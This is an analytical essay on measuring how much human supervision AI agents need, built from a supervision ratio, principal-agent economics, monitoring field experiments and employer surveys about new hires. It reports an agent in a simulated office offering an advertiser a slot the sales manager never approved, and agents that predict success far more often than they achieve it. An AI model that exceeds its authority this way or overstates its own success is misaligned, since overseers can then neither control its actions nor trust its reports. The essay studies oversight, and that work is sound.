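# How much supervision people need on delegated work, as a baseline for AI agents

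## What oversight burden is and why accuracy does not measure it

Oversight burden is the time and effort that the person responsible for delegated work spends on it. Managers ask how much of their time a new employee will take, and the same question applies now that companies hand similar work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal with little instruction in between. For example, it might repair a program by reading the files, editing them and running the tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses a similar definition, which excludes tools that only auto-complete code.

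Comparisons between agents and people usually measure how often each finishes a task correctly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agent developers largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. A manager cannot tell from those measures how much supervision the work will need. A new hire who gets nine tasks in ten right might take up an hour of the manager's week or a whole day, depending on how long the tasks take to explain, whether the hire knows when to ask, and how easily anyone can tell the good work from the bad.

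### The five parts and the supervision ratio

Oversight burden has five parts. Briefing is everything the supervisor does before the work starts, such as explaining the task and setting limits. Monitoring is watching the work as it happens. Answering questions includes dealing with exceptions, which are cases the worker can't handle and passes up to someone else. Review is inspecting finished work, and correction is fixing the problems found in review. An intervention is any time the supervisor steps in during the work, whether or not the worker asked.

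This list is close to what people do with agents in practice. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits in advance, drew up plans with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it run. Setting limits and planning both count as briefing here. Dhanorkar and colleagues treat correction as part of review, but the two need separate entries because a supervisor has to review all the work and correct only what is bad.

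Adding up the five parts in hours and dividing by the size of the work gives one number:

Supervision ratio = supervisor hours on all five parts ÷ hours a competent person would need to do the delegated work

An earlier version of this idea comes from robotics. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, defines "robot attention demand" as IE / (IE + NT). IE is the effort of interacting with the robot, roughly the time it takes, and NT is how long the robot stays useful when its user ignores it. If a robot drives usefully for eight minutes after two minutes of instruction, it takes up 20% of its user's attention. The inverse of that share, called fan-out, estimates how many robots one person can run, in this case five. The management equivalent is span of control, the number of workers one supervisor can look after.

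Their measure divides by clock time, which would mislead for agents. Suppose an agent with a supervision ratio of 25% does ten hours' worth of work in one hour. Each hour it runs then creates two and a half hours of supervision, so one person cannot keep up with even one such agent. Someone who read the 25% as a share of clock time would conclude that one person could supervise four. Dividing by the time a competent person would need for the work avoids this error. It also avoids making slow workers look more independent than they are. Measured by clock time, a worker who spends three hours on every one-hour task would seem to need only a third of the supervision.

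Some briefing takes a fixed amount of time, regardless of how much work follows. One developer in the interviews called the file of standing instructions for the agent "the most important asset", one that needs constant maintenance. Twenty hours spent on such a file add 20 percentage points to the ratio over the first 100 hours of work but only one point over 2,000, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Briefing a new employee in the first weeks affects the ratio in the same way.

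Rework is effort spent redoing what someone did wrongly, or work that is thrown away. When the worker redoes a task, the supervisor's second review counts as supervision, but the worker's hours do not. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers felt they had to re-read all of an agent's code after each fix, since the agent might have changed something else. A correction that takes three attempts can therefore require three full reviews.

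### Two workers who are right equally often

Suppose two workers each do 100 tasks and get 90 right. Each task would take a competent person an hour. The supervisor takes 12 minutes to review a task and 30 minutes to fix one that was done wrong. For simplicity, briefing, monitoring and answering questions take no time.

The flagging worker marks exactly the ten failures as doubtful. The supervisor reviews those ten (2 hours), fixes them (5 hours) and accepts the rest. Supervision takes 7 hours, a ratio of 7%. The silent worker marks nothing, so the supervisor can't tell which ten are wrong and has to check all 100 pieces (20 hours) before fixing the same ten (5 hours). Supervision then takes 25 hours, a ratio of 25%.

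The review rate is the share of finished pieces of work that a reviewer looks at, and the correction rate is the share that a reviewer changes or sends back. An escaped error is a mistake that passes review and takes effect.

| Worker and supervisor (90 of 100 tasks right in every row) | Review rate | Correction rate | Supervision ratio | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker flags the 10 failures; supervisor checks those | 10% | 10% | 7% | 0 |
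| Worker flags nothing; supervisor checks everything | 100% | 10% | 25% | 0 |
| Worker flags 20 pieces, 8 of them failures; supervisor checks those | 20% | 8% | 8% | 2 |
| Worker flags nothing; supervisor never looks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

Even if the silent worker got all 100 tasks right, supervision would still take 20 hours as long as the supervisor felt obliged to check everything. A flagging worker could fail 35 tasks in 100 and, by marking every failure, need 24.5 hours of supervision, slightly less than the silent worker who fails ten.

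Real systems with nearly equal accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents audited patient records and sent some of the results to a clinician. Two systems were right on their own in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, the more accurate system needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, and the other needed 29.6%. That is a difference of 96 records per 1,000 cases. To calculate the burden, these review rates would have to be multiplied by the time per case.

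The silent worker is realistic too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeed 22% of the time predict success 77% of the time. Better calibration alone would not be enough. A worker is well calibrated if work it rates at 90% turns out right 90% of the time. The silent worker could attach "90% sure" to every piece and be perfectly calibrated, yet save the supervisor no time. The supervisor saves time when the worker's confidence shows discrimination, meaning it is lower on failures than on successes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination separately and found calibration noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on a customer-service benchmark but not noticeably on one for general assistants.

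The 7% figure holds only if the supervisor already knows that unflagged work is sound, and the supervisor can learn this only by checking some of it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the standard rule: to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some level, the number of pieces checked must be about three divided by that level, with no errors found. For a level of 1%, that is about 300 unflagged pieces, or 60 hours of review at 12 minutes each. A supervisor recovers this time if the work goes on long enough and stays of the same kind. Probation for new employees probably serves a similar purpose, though employers don't hold it to a 95% standard.

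Work can take a long time to check even if it turns out to be perfect. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from professional tasks, reports that a task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. Reviewing every attempt would take 27% as long as having the expert do the tasks, before any corrections. The review figure comes from graders who were comparing several deliverables for a study, so an ordinary supervisor might well be quicker.

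### Escaped errors as a separate count

A supervisor who never checks the work has a burden of zero, as the last row of the table shows. Any standard based only on the ratio would rank that arrangement best, so escaped errors need their own column.

One could instead convert each escaped error into hours and add them to the ratio, but the time an error takes to deal with later varies enormously with the work. Lijo contrasts a wrong figure in a board memo with a wrong colour on a slide, and recommends reporting the number of hours per error at which the decision to supervise would change. Supervising the silent worker takes 25 hours and stops ten errors, so it saves time if an escaped error would take more than two and a half hours to deal with later. For the flagging worker, the threshold is 42 minutes. Two workers with identical accuracy can therefore justify different amounts of supervision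 on the same job.

The trade-off also appears in individual reviews. In Lijo's illustration, two analysts receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six. If we measured only time spent, the careless analyst would appear to have the assistant that is easier to manage.

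Real reviewers can spend little time on a task, feel confident and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants missed 43 of 71. They averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 on tasks where they resolved it, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Part of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the gap overstates the difference in checking time. Better tools do not necessarily prevent such misses. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a redesigned review screen let participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

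A simple model shows how oversight burden can change while the accuracy of delivered work stays the same. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Suppose an undetected defect takes up c minutes later and a repair takes R minutes now. A supervisor who knows the worker's true error rate and wants to minimize total time keeps checking until the share of work with an undetected defect falls to κ / (c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, that is about 0.85%. This threshold doesn't depend on the worker's error rate, so as long as that rate is above the threshold, a worker's improvement saves the supervisor time but doesn't reduce the errors in delivered work.

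Suppose the supervisor believes that a worker who errs 10% of the time errs only 1% of the time. In the same example, the supervisor's records show about 12 minutes saved per task, but the total time, including later repairs, rises by 33.5 minutes. Nobody could tell this supervisor from one with a better worker by looking only at the time records. The figures depend on the assumed search curve and assume that each draft has at most one defect that matters. But whatever the search curve, trusting a worker too much never makes checking take longer or reduces the number of errors that escape.

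### Needing correction, going off track and wasting effort

The question "How much supervision does it need?" combines three different problems a worker can cause. The finished result can be wrong and need correction. The worker can go off track by departing from what someone asked for or allowed, even if the result is fine. The worker can also reach the right result but waste effort on unnecessary work along the way.

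End-of-day review is worst at handling agents that go off track. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents into simulated offices for a working day. In one run, an agent acting as a television programming director updated the listings correctly and informed the right colleagues, but it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. A reviewer who checked only the schedule would find nothing to correct, and the offer had already reached the advertiser. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical matters and 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness. Professionals did the same workdays, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, where it did no better.

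Counting such departures requires a reference point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines drift as divergence from an explicit reference, which may be a goal, a plan or a policy. If nobody has written down the limits, a supervisor cannot easily tell a worker who has drifted from one who has found a better route, so catching drift with little effort tends to require more briefing. Counting interventions is a poor substitute, because the count depends partly on how much the supervisor trusts the worker. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner.

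*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) measures waste by dividing the number of steps an agent takes on a successful run by the number taken by a person who already knows the task. A worker with a ratio of three and a correction rate of zero takes extra time and money, but adds to the oversight burden only if someone has to watch the extra steps or read through what they left behind. This kind of waste belongs in the budget for the work, because counting it as supervision would make a slow, dependable worker look like one who needs close supervision.

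### Which people to compare with

A human baseline is a measurement of people on a task, used for comparison with an AI system. *STREAM*, a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited (*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025)). Those details matter at least as much for supervision as for accuracy. The professionals behind *GDPval* had 14 years of experience on average, and few managers would spend much time checking such people's work. The amount of time is unknown because Patwardhan and colleagues left the review of human work out of their calculation, though they note that such review is common.

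Data on three groups could plausibly supply the missing figure. New hires need a lot of explanation at first and, if things go well, less each month, so the figure depends on when it is measured. Trainee professionals such as junior doctors work under seniors who may have to check their work whether or not they make mistakes, and part of that time is teaching. For contractors, much of the briefing is writing a specification, and much of the review is deciding whether to accept the delivered work. The evidence on these groups includes employer surveys, hospital records, outsourcing contracts and code review logs, but hardly any of it covers all five parts of the burden.

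Whether an agent meets a human baseline can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. Suppose an agent has a supervision ratio of 15%, while a new hire has a ratio of 40% in the first month and 5% after two years. A company might adopt "no more supervision than a person would need" as its deployment threshold, the condition an agent must meet before it may do a given kind of work with a given amount of supervision. It would approve the agent if the baseline were the employee's first month, but reject it if the baseline were the same employee after two years.

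## Economic theory of supervision, and field experiments that test it

The hours a supervisor spends on a worker depend on the worker and on what the supervisor decides to check. Economists have studied that decision since the 1970s. They call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent, but this section uses "supervisor" and "worker" to avoid confusion with AI agents.

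### Checking when effort is hidden

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, use the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted. Each bears the whole strain of his own effort but gets only part of the result, so each has a reason to ease off. Their remedy is to have someone specialize in monitoring the work. Because the monitor could also slack off, they make him the owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. He then gains from every loss he prevents and bears the cost of every hour of monitoring, so he adds checks until one more would cost as much as it saves.

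Alchian and Demsetz argue in words, but the condition for checking one finished piece of work is easy to write down:

p × d × (L − R) > v

Here p is the chance that the piece contains an error, and d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one. L is the loss if the error isn't caught, R is the cost of repairing it now, and v is the cost of the check.

For the silent worker, who fails 10% of the time, this again gives a threshold of 2.5 hours per escaped error. At a 1% failure rate, with the same review and repair times, the threshold rises to 20.5 hours. It also rises when checks are unreliable. If reviewers catch only about four defects in ten, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the threshold at a 10% failure rate is 5.5 hours.

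The discussion so far covers errors the worker has already made, but a check can also change what the worker does next time. Suppose a worker can save 20 minutes on a one-hour task by skipping a step, and would lose the equivalent of 400 minutes if caught. Skipping no longer benefits the worker once the chance of getting caught reaches 20/400, or 5%. A supervisor whose reviews always reveal the skipped step therefore needs to review only one task in 20. If each review takes 12 minutes, that averages 0.6 minutes per task, a supervision ratio of 1%, compared with 20% for reviewing everything.

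Random checks save this much only if the worker knows about them, minds the penalty and is cutting corners on purpose. They don't prevent honest mistakes. When they work perfectly, they find nothing to correct, so a supervisor who judged them by the correction rate might conclude they were pointless and stop checking. A company can't dock an AI agent's pay, so it can't assume that the rate of checking that keeps people careful will also work for an agent.

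Evidence about effort can be useful even when a company can pay for results, because results depend partly on luck. A worker who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept a wage that varies with luck, and better evidence about effort can reduce that extra cost. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out exactly when imperfect information about a worker improves on a contract based on the result alone. Let f be the probability of the evidence and f_a the rate at which that probability changes with effort. The best contract ties pay to the ratio f_a/f, and a further piece of evidence is useful if and only if it changes that ratio.

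Suppose, for example, that careful workers fail 20% of the time and careless ones 60%, so a failure is three times as likely from a careless worker. The supervisor then checks the work log to see whether the worker ran the tests. Careful workers run them 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, whether or not the work goes on to fail. Both kinds of worker have an 18% chance of running the tests and still failing (0.2 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.3), so that outcome is no evidence of carelessness. The chance of skipping the tests and failing is 2% for a careful worker and 42% for a careless one. The log therefore helps the supervisor tell which failures suggest carelessness, even though it is an imperfect guide to effort, while a second report that only confirmed the failure would not.

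Monitoring a worker's effort is sometimes a waste of money. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from it when the worker is indifferent to risk, because the worker can then carry all the risk and has a full incentive to work hard. They also found no gain when the result reveals exactly what the worker did. In all other cases they found a potential gain. A contractor on a fixed price is fairly close to the risk-indifferent worker, provided the contractor can absorb a loss and the customer can judge the finished work. The customer then has little reason to watch the process, though judging the finished work is still supervision and can take up most of the supervision time.

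### Passing exceptions up

Much of what reaches a supervisor comes from workers who are trying but don't know how to handle a case, rather than from shirking. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, showed that such gaps in knowledge alone are enough to produce a hierarchy. Workers learn to handle the common cases and pass the rest to someone who has learned the rarer ones, which leaves specialists free to work on problems that few people can solve.

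The span of control follows from the supervisor's time budget:

1. Each worker handles one case per unit of time.
2. The worker can't solve a share ε of these cases, the exception rate, and passes them up.
3. Each exception takes the supervisor h units of time, where h = 1 would mean as long as the worker spends on a whole case.
4. A group of n workers therefore takes up n × h × ε of the supervisor's time.
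5. The supervisor has one unit of time, so n × h × ε = 1, which gives n = 1 / (h × ε).

With h at 0.25 and an exception rate ε of 20%, the supervision ratio h × ε is 5%, which gives a span of 1 / 0.05 = 20 workers per supervisor. If a case takes an hour, 20 workers handle 160 cases in an eight-hour day and pass 32 of them to the supervisor. At 15 minutes each, those 32 cases take the supervisor eight hours.

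That 5% covers only answering questions. If the supervisor also reviews finished work, the span falls to 1 / (hε + rq), where r is the time to review one case and q is the share of cases reviewed. If the supervisor spends 12 minutes reviewing every one-hour case, the span drops from 20 to four.

| Exception rate | Supervisor's time per exception, as a share of a case | Review of finished work | Workers per supervisor |
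|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | None | 20 |
| 10% | 0.25 | None | 40 |
| 20% | 0.50 | None | 10 |
| 20% | 0.25 | Every case, 0.2 of a case each | 4 |

The formula gives a wider span when the exception rate falls, but it assumes that workers recognize the cases they can't handle. Suppose they recognize only half of these cases and botch the rest without noticing. They then refer 10% of cases to the supervisor, and the span doubles to 40, but another 10% go wrong undetected. The workers would seem to have improved if they were judged by the number of questions they ask.

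The maximum span of 20 is also more than most supervisors could handle, because questions don't arrive evenly. Suppose questions arrive at random, answer times vary as in the simplest textbook queue, and workers carry on with other cases while they wait. With ten workers, the supervisor is busy half the time and a question waits 15 minutes on average. The average wait rises to an hour with 16 workers and nearly five hours with 19. A company that values quick answers would have to keep the span well below 20.

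The same arithmetic gives the number of management layers above the supervisor. If the supervisor can resolve three quarters of the exceptions, the remaining quarter, 5% of all cases, goes to a second-level manager. If each of those cases takes 15 minutes, that manager can serve 80 workers, or four supervisors with 20 workers each.

How much workers should learn is part of the same problem. Suppose each worker handles 1,600 cases a year, and one kind of case comes up once in 200. Each worker will ask about it eight times a year, which takes two hours of the supervisor's time. Teaching a worker to handle it would be worthwhile if it took the supervisor an hour. If it took six hours, the supervisor would need three years to recover the time, and many employees would have left by then. Briefing and answering questions are partly substitutes, and the less time a question takes, the less a worker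 needs to know beforehand. A high exception rate can therefore mean that the organization has made it easy to ask, and we can learn little about a worker from it unless we also know how long each question takes.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Real supervisors often have to approve proposals they haven't had time to understand, unlike the supervisor in Garicano's model, who knows the answer to most questions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A supervisor with the right to overrule everything may therefore have little real authority.

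In their model, a supervisor and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical at first. Some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. The supervisor and the subordinate can each put in effort to learn what the projects are worth. The supervisor succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the supervisor succeeds, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, worth αB to her on average, where α measures how closely his interests match hers. If both fail, they choose no project.

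When only the subordinate knows anything about the projects, the supervisor approves his proposal. She could legally reject it, but she would then have to do nothing or choose among projects she knows nothing about. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is sensible. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, the probability that he is informed and she is not, even though she has the formal authority.

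The supervisor decides how hard to investigate by comparing the benefit of knowing with the effort it takes. If she knows, she gets B. If she doesn't, she gets αB whenever the subordinate has found something, or eαB on average. She therefore investigates until

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

where g′(E) is the cost of a little more effort. Set B at 100. With a subordinate who finds a project half the time (e = 0.5) and whose choices are worth 80% of her own favourite (α = 0.8), her knowledge is worth 60. If both figures are 0.95, it is worth about 10. She has much less reason to look into the proposals of a capable subordinate who wants what she wants.

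A busy supervisor also investigates less because the burden of extra effort depends on her total effort, mE, where m is the number of subordinates. Suppose this burden rises in proportion to the total, and each subordinate finds a project 80% of the time. If she is informed about 40% of decisions with five subordinates, she will be informed about only 10% with 20. Of the projects that go ahead with her approval, she understands 45% in the smaller team and 12% in the larger one, although her formal authority is the same in both. The drop is steeper in the full model, because subordinates put in more effort when she interferes less.

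Deadlines have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole find that when a product will soon be obsolete, the supervisor investigates only briefly, and if her interests are close enough to the subordinate's, she approves the project without investigating. They mention company directors and outside members of thesis juries, who usually have to accept what they are given if they wait for the documents before getting involved.

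The model also differs from the theory of hidden effort in how workers respond to checking. When both sides know in advance what would be wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking improves behaviour. In Aghion and Tirole's setting, nobody knows the right project in advance. A subordinate who expects the supervisor to overrule him has less reason to look for one, so more checking reduces his effort. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always overload its supervisors somewhat, taking on more subordinates than would be profitable if the subordinates' effort stayed the same, because an overloaded supervisor can credibly promise to leave people alone. A supervisor's promise to play golf instead would not be credible, since she could always come back and check.

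That benefit depends on the subordinate working harder when he expects to get his way. This is a reasonable assumption about an ambitious division manager, but it may not hold for a software agent, which may have no preference for making decisions itself. The loss of control doesn't depend on this assumption, because it comes entirely from the supervisor's limited time.

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often supervisors overrule their subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but they point out that subordinates don't propose what they expect the supervisor to reject. The correction rate has the same problem. It may be low because the work is good, because the supervisor knows too little to object, or because the worker has learned what not to submit.

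Pay can replace some checking. When good projects earn the subordinate a bonus, he searches harder, and the supervisor gains less by overruling him, so she checks less. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. Head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses with little direct attention, but was closely involved in high-tech businesses such as aircraft engines, where results were harder to reward.

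### Fake pledges and absent teachers

Two well-known field experiments test how workers behave when they expect someone to catch them. Both concern behaviour that everyone involved knew was wrong, so they are relevant to the theory of hidden effort but don't test Aghion and Tirole's claim about initiative.

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) worked with a company that raised money by telephone for nonprofit organizations. Its callers earned more when more people agreed to donate, which gave them a reason to record pledges that nobody had made. To discourage this, the company called back some of the supposed donors and reported the false pledges it found.

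The experiment changed how much cheating callers believed the company could detect. At some call centres, the company did not tell callers about a varying share of the false pledges it had found, so they had reason to think that detection had become less likely. It also made more callbacks than before, so the researchers could measure actual cheating independently of what callers were told. Without the extra callbacks, a fall in reported cheating could have meant either more honest callers or weaker detection.

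Nagin and colleagues found that "a significant fraction" of callers cheated more when detection seemed less likely, as the theory predicts, while "a substantial proportion" did not respond. Whether callers responded was related to how they felt the company treated them in general.

Some callers don't respond to the detection rate, either because they are honest anyway or because they cheat regardless, so checking doesn't deter them. A supervisor who can't tell them from the callers who do respond has to check everyone at the rate that keeps the responsive ones honest. Some of the checking that a reliable employee faces may therefore be due to colleagues. It also follows that a company can change how much checking its staff need by changing how it treats them, without replacing anyone.

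How a company pays its workers also affects how much checking they need. Another call-centre experiment, *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, varied the pay contracts of more than 80 workers, who made more than 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers by their performance relative to one another raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. An employer who looked only at output would miss the need for extra checking under such a contract.

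*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) tested a much simpler kind of monitoring among teachers in rural India. The sample was 113 informal education centres in Udaipur district, Rajasthan, according to *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. In the treatment schools, a student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and showed enough students. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* adds that staff enforced this rule strictly and collected the cameras a few days before each pay period ended, so that teachers quickly saw the effect on their pay.

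The pay formula changed along with the monitoring. The ordinary salary was 1,000 rupees a month, about $22, for 21 days of teaching. Teachers with cameras were guaranteed 500 rupees, which covered up to ten days, and earned another 50 for each valid day after that. Their monthly pay ranged from 500 to 1,300 rupees. A teacher had to turn up for 20 days to earn the ordinary salary, and each day short of that cost 5% of the salary, down to the guaranteed minimum.

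Teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to the control schools, and children's test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Because no group of schools had cameras with the old salary, comparing the two groups can't show how much of this came from the cameras and how much from the pay. Duflo and colleagues used the ten-day threshold to investigate this. A teacher who had missed too many days could earn no further bonus that month, but still faced the same camera. When the next month began, each day of attendance again counted toward a bonus. If the camera alone made teachers come to school, attendance shouldn't change much when the chance of a bonus ended or returned.

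Duflo and colleagues modeled how teachers decide each day whether to work, and estimated that teachers responded strongly to the money. An earlier version of *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2010) concluded that the response to pay alone could explain the whole difference between the groups. That conclusion depends on the model, so it is less certain than the 21-point fall, which comes from random assignment.

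The monitoring was necessary because nobody could have calculated the attendance pay without the photographs. They were useful evidence of the kind Holmström described, because they gave the employer information about the teacher's conduct that would not affect a flat salary. They also required very little supervision. Even a minute a day spent checking each pair of pictures would be less than 0.3% of a six-hour teaching day. The figure is this low because attendance is easy to photograph. Judging the lessons would have required someone to sit in the classroom, and the better test scores are only indirect evidence of lesson quality.

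### Who looks for failures that hardly ever happen?

In Alchian and Demsetz's theory, the monitor is an owner, which gives him a reason to keep checking. Most people who check work are employees, including most who check the output of AI systems. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed what it costs to motivate them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers have to put effort into outputs that are almost always correct. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

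A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. Inspecting a case takes the reviewer effort worth $5, and a missed error costs the firm $1,000. The firm can't see whether the reviewer inspected a case, so it pays a bonus for each one that turns out right. Suppose the AI system gets 10% of cases wrong and inspection always finds the error. A reviewer who inspects always gets the bonus, and one who doesn't gets it 90% of the time. Inspecting is worth the effort only if 10% of the bonus is at least $5, so the bonus must be at least $50. The firm gains by paying $50, because inspection prevents an average loss of $100 per case.

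If the failure rate falls to 1%, the bonus has to be $500. Inspection is still worth doing in itself, since $5 of effort prevents an average loss of $10 per case. But the firm would have to pay the $500 to get it, nearly always for cases that the AI system had got right. The firm could recover that money through lower base pay only if reviewers were willing to pay to have the job, so a rational firm gives up on inspection and accepts the errors.

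Wharton lists this as one of several possible responses. Firms may also limit or delay their use of better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers engaged. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high" as AI improves.

The firm in the example could pay $500 only when the reviewer catches an error, which would average $5 per case. It would then need to verify every catch, since a reviewer paid for errors has a reason to invent them, much as the callers invented pledges. Alternatively, the firm could plant known errors. If 9% of cases contained a planted error and 1% a real one, a $50 bonus would again be enough, as long as reviewers couldn't tell the two apart. The time spent preparing convincing fakes should be counted in the oversight burden.

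Making failures predictable lowers the cost the most. Suppose the 1% of errors all fall within a recognizable tenth of the cases. The failure rate within that tenth is 10%, so the firm can pay the $50 bonus on those cases and no bonus on the rest. The average cost is then about $5 per case, a hundredth of the $500 needed if failures could occur anywhere, even though accuracy is the same. Wharton recommends the same thing in general terms, arguing that organizations do better when AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

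The same arithmetic applies to human work. A reviewer who checks a colleague with a 1% error rate is just as unlikely to find an error, and would need the same $500. Under Aghion and Tirole's equation, supervisors who bear the losses themselves also look less closely at capable subordinates who share their aims. But they cut back because looking is worth less to them, which may be quite reasonable, whereas an employee with no stake in the outcome can stop looking even where inspection would clearly be worth its cost.

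The paradox is probably milder when people do the work, for three reasons that may not apply to AI systems. Workers can lose a bonus or their job over a mistake, which gives them their own reason to be careful and makes the reviewer matter less. Good employees also tend to say when a case is unfamiliar, so more of their errors fall in cases that a reviewer will check. And supervisors read junior colleagues' work for reasons besides catching errors, such as teaching or deciding on a promotion. Neither field experiment settles whether the paradox is milder for people, because both varied the workers' incentives. A test would have to vary how often workers err and measure how carefully reviewers check.

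If the paradox holds for people, it complicates any human baseline. The hours employers report for supervising dependable staff would show how much time supervisors chose to spend, which could be well below what the work needed. An employer could test for this by having someone with a reason to be thorough recheck a sample of approved work and count the errors the supervisors missed.

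## Employer surveys of the time spent supervising new staff

In two American surveys, employers estimated how many hours their staff had spent supervising a recent hire. *On-the-Job Training* (Barron, Berger and Black, 1997) analyses both. The 1982 Employment Opportunity Pilot Project (EOPP) survey grew out of a study of federal employment programmes and included more low-income workers than a national sample would. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) paid for the 1992 survey, which covered small and large firms across the country.

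Interviewers asked each employer how many hours managers and line supervisors had spent "away from other activities giving informal individualized training or extra supervision" to the last person hired, during that person's first three months. They then asked the same question about co-workers.

| Average for the first three months | EOPP, 1982 | SBA, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of informal help from managers and supervisors | 49.3 | 59.4 |
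| Hours of informal help from co-workers | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Both together | 75.6 | 92.2 |
| Hours of formal training on site | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Hours the hire spent watching others | 54.5 | 40.7 |

Formal training took up little time, so new hires learned mostly from people who had other work to do.

### From hours to a supervision ratio

Dividing the combined hours by 520 (13 weeks of 40 hours) gives a supervision ratio of 14.5% for the EOPP hires and 17.7% for the SBA hires. Each hire took up six or seven hours of other people's time a week, so six or seven such hires would fill one person's working week, by the span-of-control formula.

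About a third of this time came from co-workers. Managers' hours alone give ratios of 9.5% and 11.4%, but leaving out co-workers would be misleading, because a manager who tells a new hire to ask a colleague passes on the work without reducing it. The hours differ in cost, though. Bishop (1994), in *The Impact of Previous Training on Productivity and Wages*, valued an hour of a supervisor's time at one and a half times an hour of a co-worker's.

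The assumed 520 hours is slightly too high. The hires that Barron and colleagues studied in more detail worked 38.0 hours a week in the EOPP data and 36.7 in the SBA data. Using those hours raises the ratios to 15.3% and 19.3%.

A larger problem is that the ratio uses the new hire's paid hours, and a competent person would have needed fewer hours to do the same work. In the EOPP data Bishop used, employers rated their hires' productivity from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 49.2 in the first two weeks and 64.7 in the next eleven, or about 62 over the whole period. At that rate, a worker rated 100 would have done the work of the 494 paid hours in 308, and using 308 hours instead raises the ratio to nearly 25%.

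| What the hours of help are divided by | EOPP | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| 520 hours | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Hours the hires actually worked | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| Hours a worker rated 100 would have needed | 24.6% | 31.0% |

The last row probably sets the standard for competence too high for EOPP, because a rating of 100 meant the best performance anyone in the job could achieve. The average hire had reached only 75.4 by the time of the interview or of leaving the firm. If that counts as competent, the EOPP ratio is 18.5%. The 31.0% for SBA is an even rougher estimate, because it assumes that SBA hires learned at the same rate as EOPP hires. A range of about 15% to 25% is therefore a safer comparison for an AI agent than the single figure of 14.5%, even before considering what the employers left out.

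### The average hire and the typical hire

Most new hires got less help than the average. Among those who got any help from managers, the median was 30 hours in both surveys, or 5.8% of 520 hours. In the SBA survey, a quarter of them got 12 hours or less, and one in twenty got 240 hours or more (at least 46%). An agent that took up 8% of a manager's time would need less supervision than the average SBA hire but more than most of them. A company that uses people as its standard therefore has to specify whether it is using the mean or the median.

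The amount of help also varied with the job. College graduates in the SBA survey received 68% more training of all kinds than high school graduates, a difference of over 100 hours. If informal help made up the same share of training for both groups, college graduates received informal help equal to about 30% of their paid hours. For companies that want agents to do professional work, that figure is probably a better baseline than the average for all hires.

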